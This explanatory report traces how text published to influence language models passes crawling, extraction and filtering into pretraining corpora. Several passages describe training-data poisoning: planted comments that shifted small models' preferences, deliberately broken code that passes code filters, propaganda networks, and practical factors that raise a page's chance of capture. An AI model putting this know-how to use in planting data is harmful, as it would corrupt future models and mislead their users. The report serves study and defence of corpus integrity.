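# How Deliberately Published Text Reaches the Web Data That Language Models Train On

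## What happens between a web page and a trained model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, according to how wrong each prediction was. The finished collection of documents used for pretraining is called the corpus. Most of a corpus usually comes from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may be contributing to a future model's training data, intentionally or not.

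Seeding means publishing text with the aim of having developers train future models on it. The term covers both bloggers who announce this aim and propaganda outlets that hide who runs them. Neither group controls what happens after publication. A crawler has to visit the page, software has to reduce it to plain text, and the text has to pass a series of filters. Most pages drop out at one of these steps.

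Few developers describe these steps in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, does so for its open models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for nearly every step. Pretraining ran on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a short third stage prepared the models for long documents. The last stage was post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant using example answers, comparisons of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct ones. Ordinary web pages matter mainly in pretraining, though a little over a fifth of the midtraining text also came from Common Crawl pages of higher measured quality.

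### The stages

Once a page is public, a crawler has to fetch it. A crawler is a program that visits web addresses and stores what the server sends back. One stored copy of one address from one visit is called a capture. The most important crawler for public corpora belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that releases a free archive of two to three billion addresses roughly every month. It picks these addresses largely by how well other sites link to them. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, call Common Crawl the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets. All three work for Common Crawl, but corpus builders' own accounts support this. The web text of Olmo 3, for example, comes from 104 Common Crawl archives. The paper also points out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

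Text extraction then turns the page's HTML into plain text and discards menus, adverts and code. Next, developers filter the text. Some filters apply fixed rules about length, repetition or the share of symbols, and some identify the language. Others are quality classifiers, small models that score documents so that developers can drop the low scorers. Near-duplicate removal deletes documents that are almost the same as one already kept. Finally, developers set mixture weights, which determine how often training samples each source relative to its size, and start the training run.

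For its web text the Olmo team recorded these losses:

| Point in the process | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the archives | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The last figure is just under 4% of the first, but a particular text's chance of surviving is not necessarily 4%. Common Crawl visits many sites repeatedly, so the same page can appear in dozens of archives. Duplicate removal is supposed to leave one copy, in which case the text survives even though most of its copies are gone. The filters are more likely to eliminate a text entirely, since they removed 84.6% of the documents outright.

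A document that survives these steps may still not be used for training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the remaining web documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and their method could leave out the lowest levels and repeat the highest up to seven times. Across all sources, their cleaned pool held 9.97 billion documents and their training mixture held 3.87 billion, so they left out well over half of the pool.

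Other teams arrange the steps differently. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing Common Crawl data, describes existing pipelines as varied in their filtering and duplicate removal but largely alike in core design. An AI company's pipeline, described in the Reflection Team's newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), fits this pattern. The company began with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. It first removed exact copies, which left 97 billion pages. It then sorted the documents by subject, removed near-duplicates, and finally applied quality rules and classifiers.

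Text can also reach training data by routes other than a general web crawl. The Allen Institute ran its own crawler for academic PDFs, took code from a dataset of GitHub repositories and added Wikipedia as a separate source. Each route has its own stages, so a text that doesn't get through one may get through another.

### Why one weak stage is enough

Along any single route, the chance of inclusion is the product of the chances at each stage. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, set this out as a formula in their study of whether text planted in website comments could reach a corpus. Their first factor is the chance that a stranger can place text on a page at all. A publisher who owns the site can drop that factor, and if the final selection counts as a stage of its own, the formula becomes:

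P(included) = P(captured) × P(survives cleaning, given capture) × P(used in training, given survival)

In an invented example, a crawler captures half of a site's pages, a fifth of those remain after extraction, filtering and duplicate removal, and training uses half of what remains. A page's chance of being used in training is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, or fifty pages in a thousand. If the site's owner turns most crawlers away and the chance of capture falls to one in a thousand, with the other two chances unchanged, the overall chance drops to one in ten thousand. Better writing could raise it to one in a thousand at most, even if every captured page were kept and used, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. In the first case, a publisher could at best double the result by improving capture, but could increase it fivefold by getting every captured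 page through cleaning.

Adverts are a real example of a stage with a pass rate near zero. Graf and colleagues found that planting text in adverts fails almost entirely, even though automated auctions place them on a vast number of pages. Common Crawl stores the HTML that a server sends without running the page's scripts, and adverts load only when those scripts run, so the archive holds an empty slot instead of the advert. Comments are usually in the HTML itself, and the study estimated a small but workable chance of about 0.13% for them.

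Opponents of AI have run into the same difficulty. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced eight public web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of machine-generated text for crawlers. Common Crawl held such text from only three, so the text at the other five could not reach models through Common Crawl, whatever its quality. Of those five, one site blocked AI crawlers, another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, and another returned only "too many requests" errors to the crawler.

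The words "given capture" and "given survival" matter because the right figure for each stage is the one for documents like the text in question. An average over the whole web can be badly misleading. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, material that the company's software classed as general English shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion between sorting and the end of filtering, so about 7% survived. Material classed as science and engineering shrank from 6.9 trillion to 2.3 trillion, so about 33% survived. Two equally careful essays could therefore have very different chances of survival because of their subjects.

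A thousand pages do not have a thousand independent chances of reaching the training data. If they are all on one site, a single rule blocking crawlers can exclude them all. Spreading them over many sites avoids that, but if the pages repeat one another, duplicate removal may reduce them to a few.

Weighting complicates the last factor because it determines both whether training uses a text and how many times. Reflection's training run went through its English web text about 1.5 times on average and its web text in other languages 0.71 times, so some of the text that had passed every filter went unused.

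### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can repeat a claim from a web page that its model was never trained on. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, and the model writes an answer from the pages they find. This process is called retrieval. Suppose a hotel publishes a page on Monday praising its own breakfast, and on Tuesday a chatbot recommends the breakfast and links to the page. The model's weights are the same on both days. The page reached the answer through a search engine, without going through the stages above.

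Text must enter the training corpus to influence a model's weights, but entering it does not guarantee influence. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text to which they had added short passages favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then measured which of two otherwise identical answers a model rated as more likely. Without the planted text, the largest model preferred the favoured name 52.5% of the time. When planted passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the figure was 71.5%. The models did not use search, so the preference must have come from the weights. Much of it disappeared once the team trained the model further to follow instructions, after which the figures were 54.0% with planted text and 51.3% without.

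Many reports of "poisoned" chatbots concern retrieval rather than training. Retrieval can pick up a new page within days, and the effect ends when the page disappears or the search engine stops returning it. Through training, a page can affect answers only after a developer releases a model built on a newer corpus, and deleting the page afterwards does not change that model. If a claim disappears when the question is repeated with web search switched off, retrieval was probably responsible.

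It is often unclear from an anecdote whether a model saw a text in training or found it through a web search. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander mentions in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own old posts.

### Who seeds, and why

The people most open about seeding training data are essayists and programmers. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that much of the value of writing now lies in getting it into language models, and that people who stay silent erase their facts, values and preferences from the future. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, says he writes so much partly to get his ideas into training data early, and he hopes that models will pass them on to other human readers. A LessWrong forum post, *where should one post to get into the training data*, asks whether a file that invites crawlers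 in, or more links to a site, would raise the chances of inclusion.

Alexander himself doubts that publishing text for models to train on works, at least for changing what they believe. He expects developers to settle sensitive questions in later training. If a model did simply average its corpus, one essay would have almost no effect unless its author flooded the web with thousands of related books, and a model that could think the question through for itself would have little need of the essay. Goedecke agrees that writing to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless. Neither objection applies much to the more modest aim of passing on information, on which most of the open writers' case rests.

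Companies want models to speak well of their products, and a trade called generative engine optimization (GEO) sells help with this, through retrieval as well as training. State propaganda networks, such as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, want to spread political claims. Both use the model to reach its users. Some opponents of AI instead want to make the model worse. Poison Fountain, a service that Zhang and colleagues examined, supplies crawlers with text and program code containing deliberate errors. Such projects are a small part of the opposition. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that the study found in Reddit communities devoted to the dispute involved data poisoning, and far more involved altering images to hinder training. Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, exists mainly to waste their time, so any of its text that ends up in a corpus is closer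 to a by-product than to seeding. Researchers who test the risk mostly avoid adding to it. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments on stored pages and private test sites, and posted none on the live web.

These cases differ morally in whether the publisher is open about the aim and whether the text is true. Standard pipelines test for neither. Their closest check is a blocklist of addresses known for spam or adult content, which is based on a source's reputation rather than the accuracy of particular claims. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers found invented functions, broken logic or other defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they checked, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a published set of filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The test assumes that someone first uploads the code to a public repository, because those filters are applied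 to code collected from such repositories. It still shows that the filters judge whether a document has the form of working code. Zhang and colleagues advise corpus builders to verify content directly or check where it came from.

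## Will a crawler fetch the page

For most publishers, the first factor in the formula, P(captured), is mainly the chance that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visits the page. In *URL seeds?*, Allison (2024) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list where each crawl gets its starting addresses. Sebastian Nagel, who worked out the method, replied that the crawl is a stratified sample, which means it divides the web into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number of pages from each. The strata are registered domains, such as example.org with all its subdomains. The number of pages Common Crawl draws from a domain depends on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when fewer links separate a site from all other sites.

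Under this rule, a domain that nobody links to gets very few places and a well-linked domain gets many more, regardless of how well their pages are written. Paris and colleagues also mention other settings: a budget for each host (blog.example.org and shop.example.org are two hosts on one domain), minimum centrality ranks, and cutoffs for deleting addresses from the list.

The crawler has to know a page's address before it can choose the page. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses and builds each month's list from the previous version. New addresses come from links and from sitemaps, files in which a site lists its own pages. In April 2017, for example, Common Crawl added 390 million addresses within two links of the home pages of the 16 million top-ranked hosts. In the mailing-list discussion *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt, 2022), Nagel said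 that sitemaps supplied addresses from about 12 million domains, while the crawl as a whole reached more than 30 million. Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, added that the crawler took only some of the sitemap links, and only from "important" domains.

This partly answers the LessWrong question about links and invitation files. Links can help by revealing an address and by raising the domain's rank. An invitation file adds nothing if the site already admits the crawler, unless the file also points to a sitemap. Common Crawl found 584,107 llms.txt files, which are plain-text guides meant for language models, in its July 2026 crawl. Nothing in Nagel's description suggests that such a file affects which pages the crawler picks.

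### How harmonic centrality works

Each month Common Crawl builds a graph of the links between domains from three months of crawls, and ranks every domain in it. Common Crawl gives the score of a site v as:

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over every other site u

Here d(v,u) is the number of links a reader would have to follow to get from site u to site v. The distance runs in that direction because Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) defines the score as how reachable a site is from all the others. A site that links directly to v adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to v adds nothing.

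In an invented web of five sites, a university and a blog both link to a newspaper, a forum links to the university, and a shop links to the forum. There are no other links.

| Site | Distance from the sites that can reach it | H |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | University 1, blog 1, forum 2, shop 3 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.83 |
| University | Forum 1, shop 2 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 |
| Forum | Shop 1 | 1 |
| Blog | None | 0 |
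| Shop | None | 0 |

Now suppose the blog gains one link. A link from the shop, which no other site links to, raises the blog's score from 0 to 1. A link from the newspaper raises it to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08, because the university, forum and shop can then reach the blog too.

PageRank, the older and better-known measure, divides each site's score among the sites it links to, so PR(v) is the sum of PR(u)/L(u) over all sites u that link to v, where L(u) is the number of links leaving u. Common Crawl says this makes PageRank easy to inflate with link farms (groups of sites that exist to link to one another), and that harmonic centrality is harder to game.

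Some rough arithmetic supports the claim. In the graph for November 2025 to January 2026, Common Crawl counted 32.4 million domains that could all reach one another through links. If every other domain in that group were four links away from a given member (an invented distance), the group would contribute about 8.1 million to the member's score. A farm of a thousand new domains linking directly to that member would add only 1,000. But a site outside the group with a single link from the same member would be at most five links from all the others, giving it a score of at least about 6.5 million. One link from a well-connected domain can therefore raise an outside site's score far more than many links from a farm.

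It is less clear whether the ranking picks out the right sites. In the 2022 discussion, Lindahl wished for an independent check on it. Nagel had compared it with other public rankings and felt unable to say which was better. Those rankings listed only the top million sites, and he needed scores for many more. The graph also counts links to images, fonts and program libraries, so a domain can rank high without anyone recommending its text. Publishers can find their rank in files that Common Crawl releases free with each graph, although its simpler lookup page covers only the top 1,000 domains.

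### How much a monthly crawl holds

Common Crawl's latest crawls are similar in size. It lists 2.17 billion pages for September 2026 and 2.16 billion for October. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, with about 0.7 billion new addresses, which no earlier crawl had visited. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million domains, with 479 million new addresses.

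New addresses made up 23% of the June crawl and about a third of the August one. The June crawl averaged about 62 pages per domain, 14 of them new. A small site will probably get fewer, because higher-ranked domains are allowed more pages and pull the average up. Nagel put the number of YouTube pages in the crawl at a few hundred thousand in 2022, which he called a ridiculously small fraction of the site.

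Common Crawl reaches fewer domains than it did a year ago. Its crawl covered 39 million domains in July 2025 (Vaughan, *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, 2025) and 37.1 million in February 2026 (Common Crawl, *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). In August 2026 the number was 15% lower than in July 2025. Common Crawl says that monthly size varies with the supply of starting addresses, the schedule for revisits and operating problems. Any of these could explain the fall, and so could more blocking by site owners.

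Common Crawl knows of far more domains than it visits. Its link graph for June to August 2026 contains 119.7 million domains, 3.6 times as many as the August crawl reached. The comparison is rough, because a domain enters the graph when a crawled page links to it, even if the domain is dead or serves only images, and because three crawls together reach more domains than one. The earlier graph gives a better idea of the gap. Of its 122.3 million domains, 76.6 million had no outgoing links. The crawler must have fetched something from the other 45.7 million to record their links. Some of the 76.6 million are probably live sites that don't link to other domains, but the crawler likely never visited many of them in the three months the graph covers.

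None of this gives the share of the web that Common Crawl holds, which Behrendt had asked for. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that the question has no answer because servers generate many pages on request and could do so endlessly. Lindahl agreed that the web is infinite. Any coverage figure therefore depends on which part of the web someone chooses to count.

### From a domain's chances to a page's chances

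Paris and colleagues estimate coverage from the overlap between crawls. Their model treats the crawlable web as an urn with a fixed number of items in it. In each round the crawler draws a fraction c of the items, the coverage. Then a fraction α of the items survives to the next round, and new ones replace the rest. An item from one crawl appears again Δt crawls later only if it survives all the rounds in between and the crawler then draws it, so the expected overlap is:

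g(Δt) = c × α^Δt

If, for example, coverage were 0.8 and survival were 0.9, 72% of one crawl's items would reappear in the next crawl and 65% in the one after. In real data, the rate at which overlaps shrink as the gap between crawls grows gives the survival rate, and extending the curve back to a gap of zero gives the coverage.

The team also measured how many different domains a run of consecutive crawls collects in total. If all domains behaved alike, this running total and the pairwise overlap would give the same coverage and survival. On 51 Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2025 the results differed, because pairwise overlap mostly reflects domains that keep reappearing, whereas the running total mostly reflects new ones. The team largely reconciled the two by splitting the urn into a persistent core, which never disappears and is captured by every crawl, and a shell of domains that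 come and go. The core was then about 0.4 of the domains on both measurements. The two still gave somewhat different coverage for the shell, which the team takes as evidence that the domains in the shell don't all behave alike either.

To stay in the urn, a domain must remain both online and eligible under Common Crawl's own rules. A domain that the crawler misses for several months and then finds again may look like a new arrival.

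The paper puts Common Crawl's coverage per crawl at about 0.78 for domains. That sounds high partly because the urn holds only domains that the crawler might plausibly visit. Dividing August's 33.1 million domains by 0.78 gives an urn of about 42 million, which is little more than a third of the domains in the link graph. (This is only a rough guide, since the team fitted the model to earlier crawls.)

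More importantly for a publisher, a domain counts as covered if the crawler captures even one of its pages. Suppose a site has 1,000 pages and the crawler captures 60 whenever it visits. If the domain's coverage is 0.78, an average page's chance of being captured in any one month is 0.78 × 0.06, or just under 5%. Over twelve monthly crawls, its chance of being captured at least once would be about 44% if the months were independent. They aren't, because the crawler may keep returning to the home page and never pick a page deep in the archive, and anything that keeps that page out in January will probably keep it out in February too.

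Suganthan Mohanadasan, who writes about search, compared his small site's sitemap with Common Crawl's July crawl and found 42 of his 97 pages there, according to Search Engine Journal. One of his articles was in only one of the last twelve crawls. That copy was stored under the address of a newsletter link, with tracking codes attached, so a search for the article's normal address could easily have missed it.

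Absence from one month's archive is also weak evidence of exclusion because the crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely do (Common Crawl, 2026). On Common Crawl's own website, the number of pages it has fetched and considers fresh is much larger than the number it fetches in a single crawl. An essay that its author never edits may therefore be in the January archive and missing from the next five. Corpus builders who combine many archives, as the Olmo 3 team did, can still pick it up. Common Crawl also reports that the overlap in identical content between monthly archives is so small that it is comparable with the 1% error in the estimate, although a page counts as different content if even its date line has changed.

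Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, estimated coverage of individual addresses, but for a different crawl. They applied the simple version of the urn model to 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021. They estimated that the crawls captured about 46% of reachable addresses and that about 27% of addresses disappeared each year, a half-life of 2.2 years. On those figures, about 34% of the addresses in one crawl would appear in a crawl a year later.

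Common Crawl's coverage of single addresses is presumably much lower than 46%, because the German crawls went far deeper into each site. Each German crawl collected about 100 million records from roughly 150 universities, or some 670,000 per university, while Common Crawl takes 62 pages from an average domain. The 46% may also be too high for the German crawls, because the method assumes that all addresses are about equally likely to be crawled. When some pages are more likely to be crawled than others, crawls overlap more than chance would predict, which can make coverage look better than it is. Dobra and Fienberg found a similar problem in early estimates of the size of the web. When they allowed for unequal chances of capture, their estimate came out about two and a half times the original.

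### What stops a capture

Site owners can refuse crawlers in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Lindahl told Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, always obeys the file. A rule blocking CCBot from a page therefore reduces P(captured) through Common Crawl to zero from then on, however many sites link to the page. If a site has no robots.txt, the standard allows crawlers to assume that there are no restrictions.

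Some owners don't know they have such a rule. Common Crawl quotes Ash Nallawalla, a search specialist whose manager asked why an AI platform mentioned obscure competitors but not the company's leading brand. He found that the company had been blocking CCBot for years. Common Crawl has an interest in persuading people to unblock its crawler, and the story doesn't establish that the block caused the omission, but a publisher can easily check for a block first.

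Rate limits matter less for most sites. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot waits a few seconds between requests to a site, obeys any longer delay set in robots.txt, and slows down when a server returns an error or a "too many requests" response. At one request every five seconds, it could make about 240,000 requests to a site in two weeks, roughly the length of a monthly crawl, and few sites have that many pages. The danger is a server that returns an error for every request, as one of the Reddit-disclosed sources of machine-generated text did.

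A crawler can also be blocked before it reaches the site, and robots.txt won't show this. Many sites use a content delivery network, a service that delivers the site's pages to visitors and can block unwanted visitors. Relevant Audience's *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, a marketing agency's summary of Common Crawl's guide for site owners, reports that Cloudflare, one of the largest such services, has blocked AI crawlers by default on every new domain since 1 July 2025. Cloudflare's service for managing customers' robots.txt files reached a further 3.8 million domains. By comparison, about 492,000 sites name CCBot in robots.txt, roughly 95% of them to block it. If these figures are right, a provider's default settings may now keep crawlers out of more sites than owners' own decisions about CCBot do.

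A new blog is particularly exposed to such a default, because its owner may have openly invited crawlers without ever checking the network's settings. Common Crawl advises owners to look for CCBot, GPTBot and ClaudeBot in their logs. If the network blocks a crawler, the request may never reach the site's server, so the absence of these crawlers from the server's log can be a sign of blocking.

CCBot doesn't log in or send cookies, so it can't reach members' areas or private forums. It can still get articles behind paywalls that use a script to hide the text after the server has sent it. CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it stores the whole article, provided that robots.txt allows the visit.

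The same limitation that keeps adverts out of the archive can also leave an article's page blank if a script, usually JavaScript, loads the text. The archive still counts the blank page as a successful capture, so the publisher may find the address in the index even though the archive has none of the text. An author can test for this by opening the page's source code in a browser and searching for a sentence from the article. If the sentence isn't there, CCBot won't get it either. Having the server send the page with the text already in it fixes the problem.

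Very large documents may lose their endings. Common Crawl keeps only the first 5 MiB of each document, and before March 2025 it kept only 1 MiB. 5 MiB holds several novels' worth of plain English, so an ordinary essay is safe, but a large PDF or a page with images embedded in its code can exceed the limit.

### The developers' own crawlers

A page that Common Crawl misses may still reach a model through a developer's own crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot or Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent. Google-Extended is a name used in robots.txt rather than a separate crawler. Visibility Trace, an online guide with no named author, says it controls whether Google may use for AI what its ordinary search crawler, Googlebot, has already fetched. OpenAI also has a separate crawler for ChatGPT's web search, OAI-SearchBot, so a visit from OAI-SearchBot is evidence about retrieval, not training.

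The same guide says that ClaudeBot and OAI-SearchBot fetch only static HTML, while Googlebot runs a page's scripts in a delayed second pass. The Gray Company, a marketing agency, likewise says that Google runs JavaScript and that AI companies generally don't. If so, text that appears only after a script runs could reach Google's models but not its rivals'. Both descriptions come from outsiders, who might not notice if a developer changed its crawler.

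Compliance with robots.txt matters more for developers' own crawlers than for Common Crawl's, because outsiders cannot inspect what a developer has collected. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that major AI crawlers generally respect the file. Kim and colleagues found only moderate compliance, and some of the violations came from bots that used another crawler's name. In June 2024, press reports accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of ignoring robots.txt. The following month, 26 reputable news sites that had given its crawler partial access blocked it completely.

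A site that refuses one crawler can still be open to others. In May 2025, a larger number of reputable news sites refused OpenAI's GPTBot than Common Crawl's CCBot, so at least some of them refused GPTBot but left their pages open to CCBot. Anyone, including OpenAI, can download Common Crawl's archive for free.

### Which sites refuse crawlers

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined whether reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. They took 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets by hand, and checked the sites' robots.txt files for rules against 63 AI-related crawler names. Among sites that had a file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites completely blocked at least one of these crawlers. Misinformation sites were less likely to have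 a file, and if sites without one are counted as open, the figures become 58% and 7%.

For particular crawlers, the share of sites refusing all access in May 2025 was:

| Name in robots.txt | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Google-Extended (Google) | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 42.2% | 3.0% |

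The gap is fairly new. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, only 23% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler. By January 2024, half of them did. Among the misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025.

Popularity may explain some of the difference, because popular sites tend to have more staff and more to protect. The study found that the two groups behaved similarly among the most popular sites. They diverged clearly among less popular sites, which suggests that popularity isn't the whole explanation. Of the 14 misinformation sites that the team could reach among the world's 10,000 most visited domains, 10 placed no complete ban on any AI crawler.

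The team also tested whether sites actually serve their pages to AI crawlers. They requested each site's home page several times, changing only the crawler name in the request, and counted a site as blocking if it returned the page under a neutral name but not under an AI crawler's. By this measure, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot. For Anthropic-AI, an older Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Among the sites that blocked both names, nearly half of the reputable ones also refused both in robots.txt, but only one misinformation site did. Counting robots.txt rules alone therefore exaggerates how open misinformation sites are, at least to Anthropic. The team didn't run this test for CCBot or GPTBot.

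The robots.txt figures still matter for Common Crawl, which obeys the file. Misinformation sites made up 13% of the sites in the study that had a file. Excluding sites that refuse CCBot, at the May 2025 rates, raises that share to about 23%. This is a rough calculation from a list of mostly English-language news outlets. It counts sites, not words, and leaves out blocks that robots.txt doesn't show and whatever happens to a page after capture. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't examine any training data, so they can't say whether models have learned from a worse mix of news. But a publisher who wants to be crawled, honest or not, now has less competition from established newspapers than in 2023.

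## Will the text pass extraction and quality filters

Suppose a beekeeper writes 1,200 words on her blog about why colonies die in winter, and Common Crawl captures the page. The stored HTML contains her article along with a menu, a cookie notice, a small table of hive weights and a dozen readers' comments. Before the article can enter a corpus, software has to separate it from the rest of the page, recognise it as English, test it against fixed rules and give it a score. The rules and scores below come from published pipelines.

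### Extraction

Many captures contain very little usable text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that 58% of Common Crawl's captures yield at least 500 characters of clean text, or roughly eighty English words.

Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, which older corpora such as Google's C4 used as their starting point. This version tends to include menus and other clutter, so most newer corpora extract text from the HTML with a separate program. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared extraction methods by training models on the text each one produced. Training on Common Crawl's own text gave an average benchmark score of 40.6%, compared with 44.0% to 44.7% for text from three widely used extractors, Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText.

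*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains how the three extractors differ. jusText cuts a page into blocks and discards those that look like clutter, based on their length, how much of the text is links, and how often common words such as "the" and "of" appear. Trafilatura also uses rules, but it is designed to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse relies on HTML tags and simple patterns, which makes it fast.

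Any of these extractors should keep the beekeeper's paragraphs, but they may drop or garble her table. jusText generally deletes tables, Resiliparse keeps them but sometimes runs columns together, and Trafilatura can lose the contents of cells. When Li and colleagues added table-heavy pages to the training data of models with 7 billion weights, the models scored 11.9% on questions about tables when Resiliparse had extracted the pages, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText.

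For ordinary prose, the three extractors led to similar benchmark scores, but the pages that survived filtering were very different. The team ran the same captures through each extractor and then through identical filters. Of the pages that survived under at least one extractor, 61% survived under only one. Near-copies could explain some of this, since each run might keep a different copy of the same text, but a second round of duplicate removal on the combined pages cut the number of tokens by only 7–8%. Small differences in the extracted text apparently changed whether pages passed the later filters. On 7.6% of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for 80% or more of those pages.

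What happens to a page therefore varies from corpus to corpus. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used Trafilatura for its FineWeb corpus. The DCLM corpus, from a large group of universities and companies, and Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, both use Resiliparse. NVIDIA used jusText for Nemotron-CC because it produced 28.6% more high-scoring tokens than Trafilatura. Li and colleagues got slightly fewer tokens from jusText than from Trafilatura, probably because they decided what to keep with a different classifier from NVIDIA's.

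### Language and fixed rules

Next, a language identifier estimates how likely the text is to be English. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used a minimum score of 0.65, whereas NVIDIA used 0.3. An ordinary English article easily passes both. In a sample of raw Common Crawl pages, Zhang and colleagues found that only 24.3% passed as English. Pages that mix languages are more likely to score near the threshold.

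The fixed rules that follow mostly come from two older corpora. C4's rules delete lines that don't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, very short lines, and lines that mention JavaScript or cookie policies. They drop whole documents that are too short, or that contain a curly bracket, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or any word on a list of "bad words". The curly bracket rule is a crude way to exclude program code, so it also removes articles that only quote some.

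The other set of rules comes from MassiveText, the corpus for DeepMind's model Gopher. They check a document's length, whether it contains common English words, and how much it repeats itself. FineWeb uses these rules directly, and DCLM and Dolma 3 use rules derived from them. Dolma 3's software applies its blocklist of addresses and also removes documents that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves heavily, or contain common spam phrases.

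Penedo and colleagues took a crawl that had already been filtered with the Gopher rules and deduplicated, then measured how much text several of C4's rules removed from it. They also added three rules of their own.

| Rule | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| C4: delete lines without closing punctuation | about 30% |
| C4: limits on word length | 4.3% |
| C4: drop documents with a curly bracket | 2.8% |
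| FineWeb: drop documents if 12% or fewer of their lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| FineWeb: drop documents if 10% or more of their characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% |
| FineWeb: drop documents if 67% or more of their lines are under 30 characters | 3.7% |

FineWeb's developers left out C4's punctuation rule because they decided it removed too much text. To find their own rules, they compared more than fifty statistics across a better and a worse version of one old crawl, and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. This gave them 16 candidate rules. They trained small models on data filtered by each rule and kept the three that helped most, which together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

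FineWeb's rules can exclude poems, even though nobody at Hugging Face decided that poems make bad training data. If the beekeeper also posts a forty-line poem in which only four lines (10%) end in punctuation, FineWeb drops the page. A parts list or a timetable can fail for the same reason. Her article passes because it is written in full paragraphs.

The rules also remove text that other parts of the same pipeline would rate highly. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that a standard set of rules removed 18.1% of the tokens that a quality classifier had scored as good. Their test model scored 54.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when they applied the rules to every document, and 57.5% when they exempted high-scoring documents. According to *FLUX*, most pipelines keep or drop whole documents, so they lose good passages on cluttered pages. Its method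 kept 11.1% more tokens than FineWeb's and still led to better benchmark scores, though only in tests on a small model.

Of the English pages in Zhang and colleagues' raw sample, 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived C4's.

### How the main classifiers learned what to keep

The builders of a quality classifier give it examples of text they want more of, or scores from a larger model, and it learns which features of a text go with them. It has no definition of good writing, so its ratings depend heavily on the choice of examples.

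In *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind DCLM, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several quality-filtering methods by training models that differed only in their data. The best method was one of the simplest. It uses fastText, a program that represents a document as a collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages used as negative examples. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts in Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of difficult things. DCLM keeps the 10% of documents that score highest.

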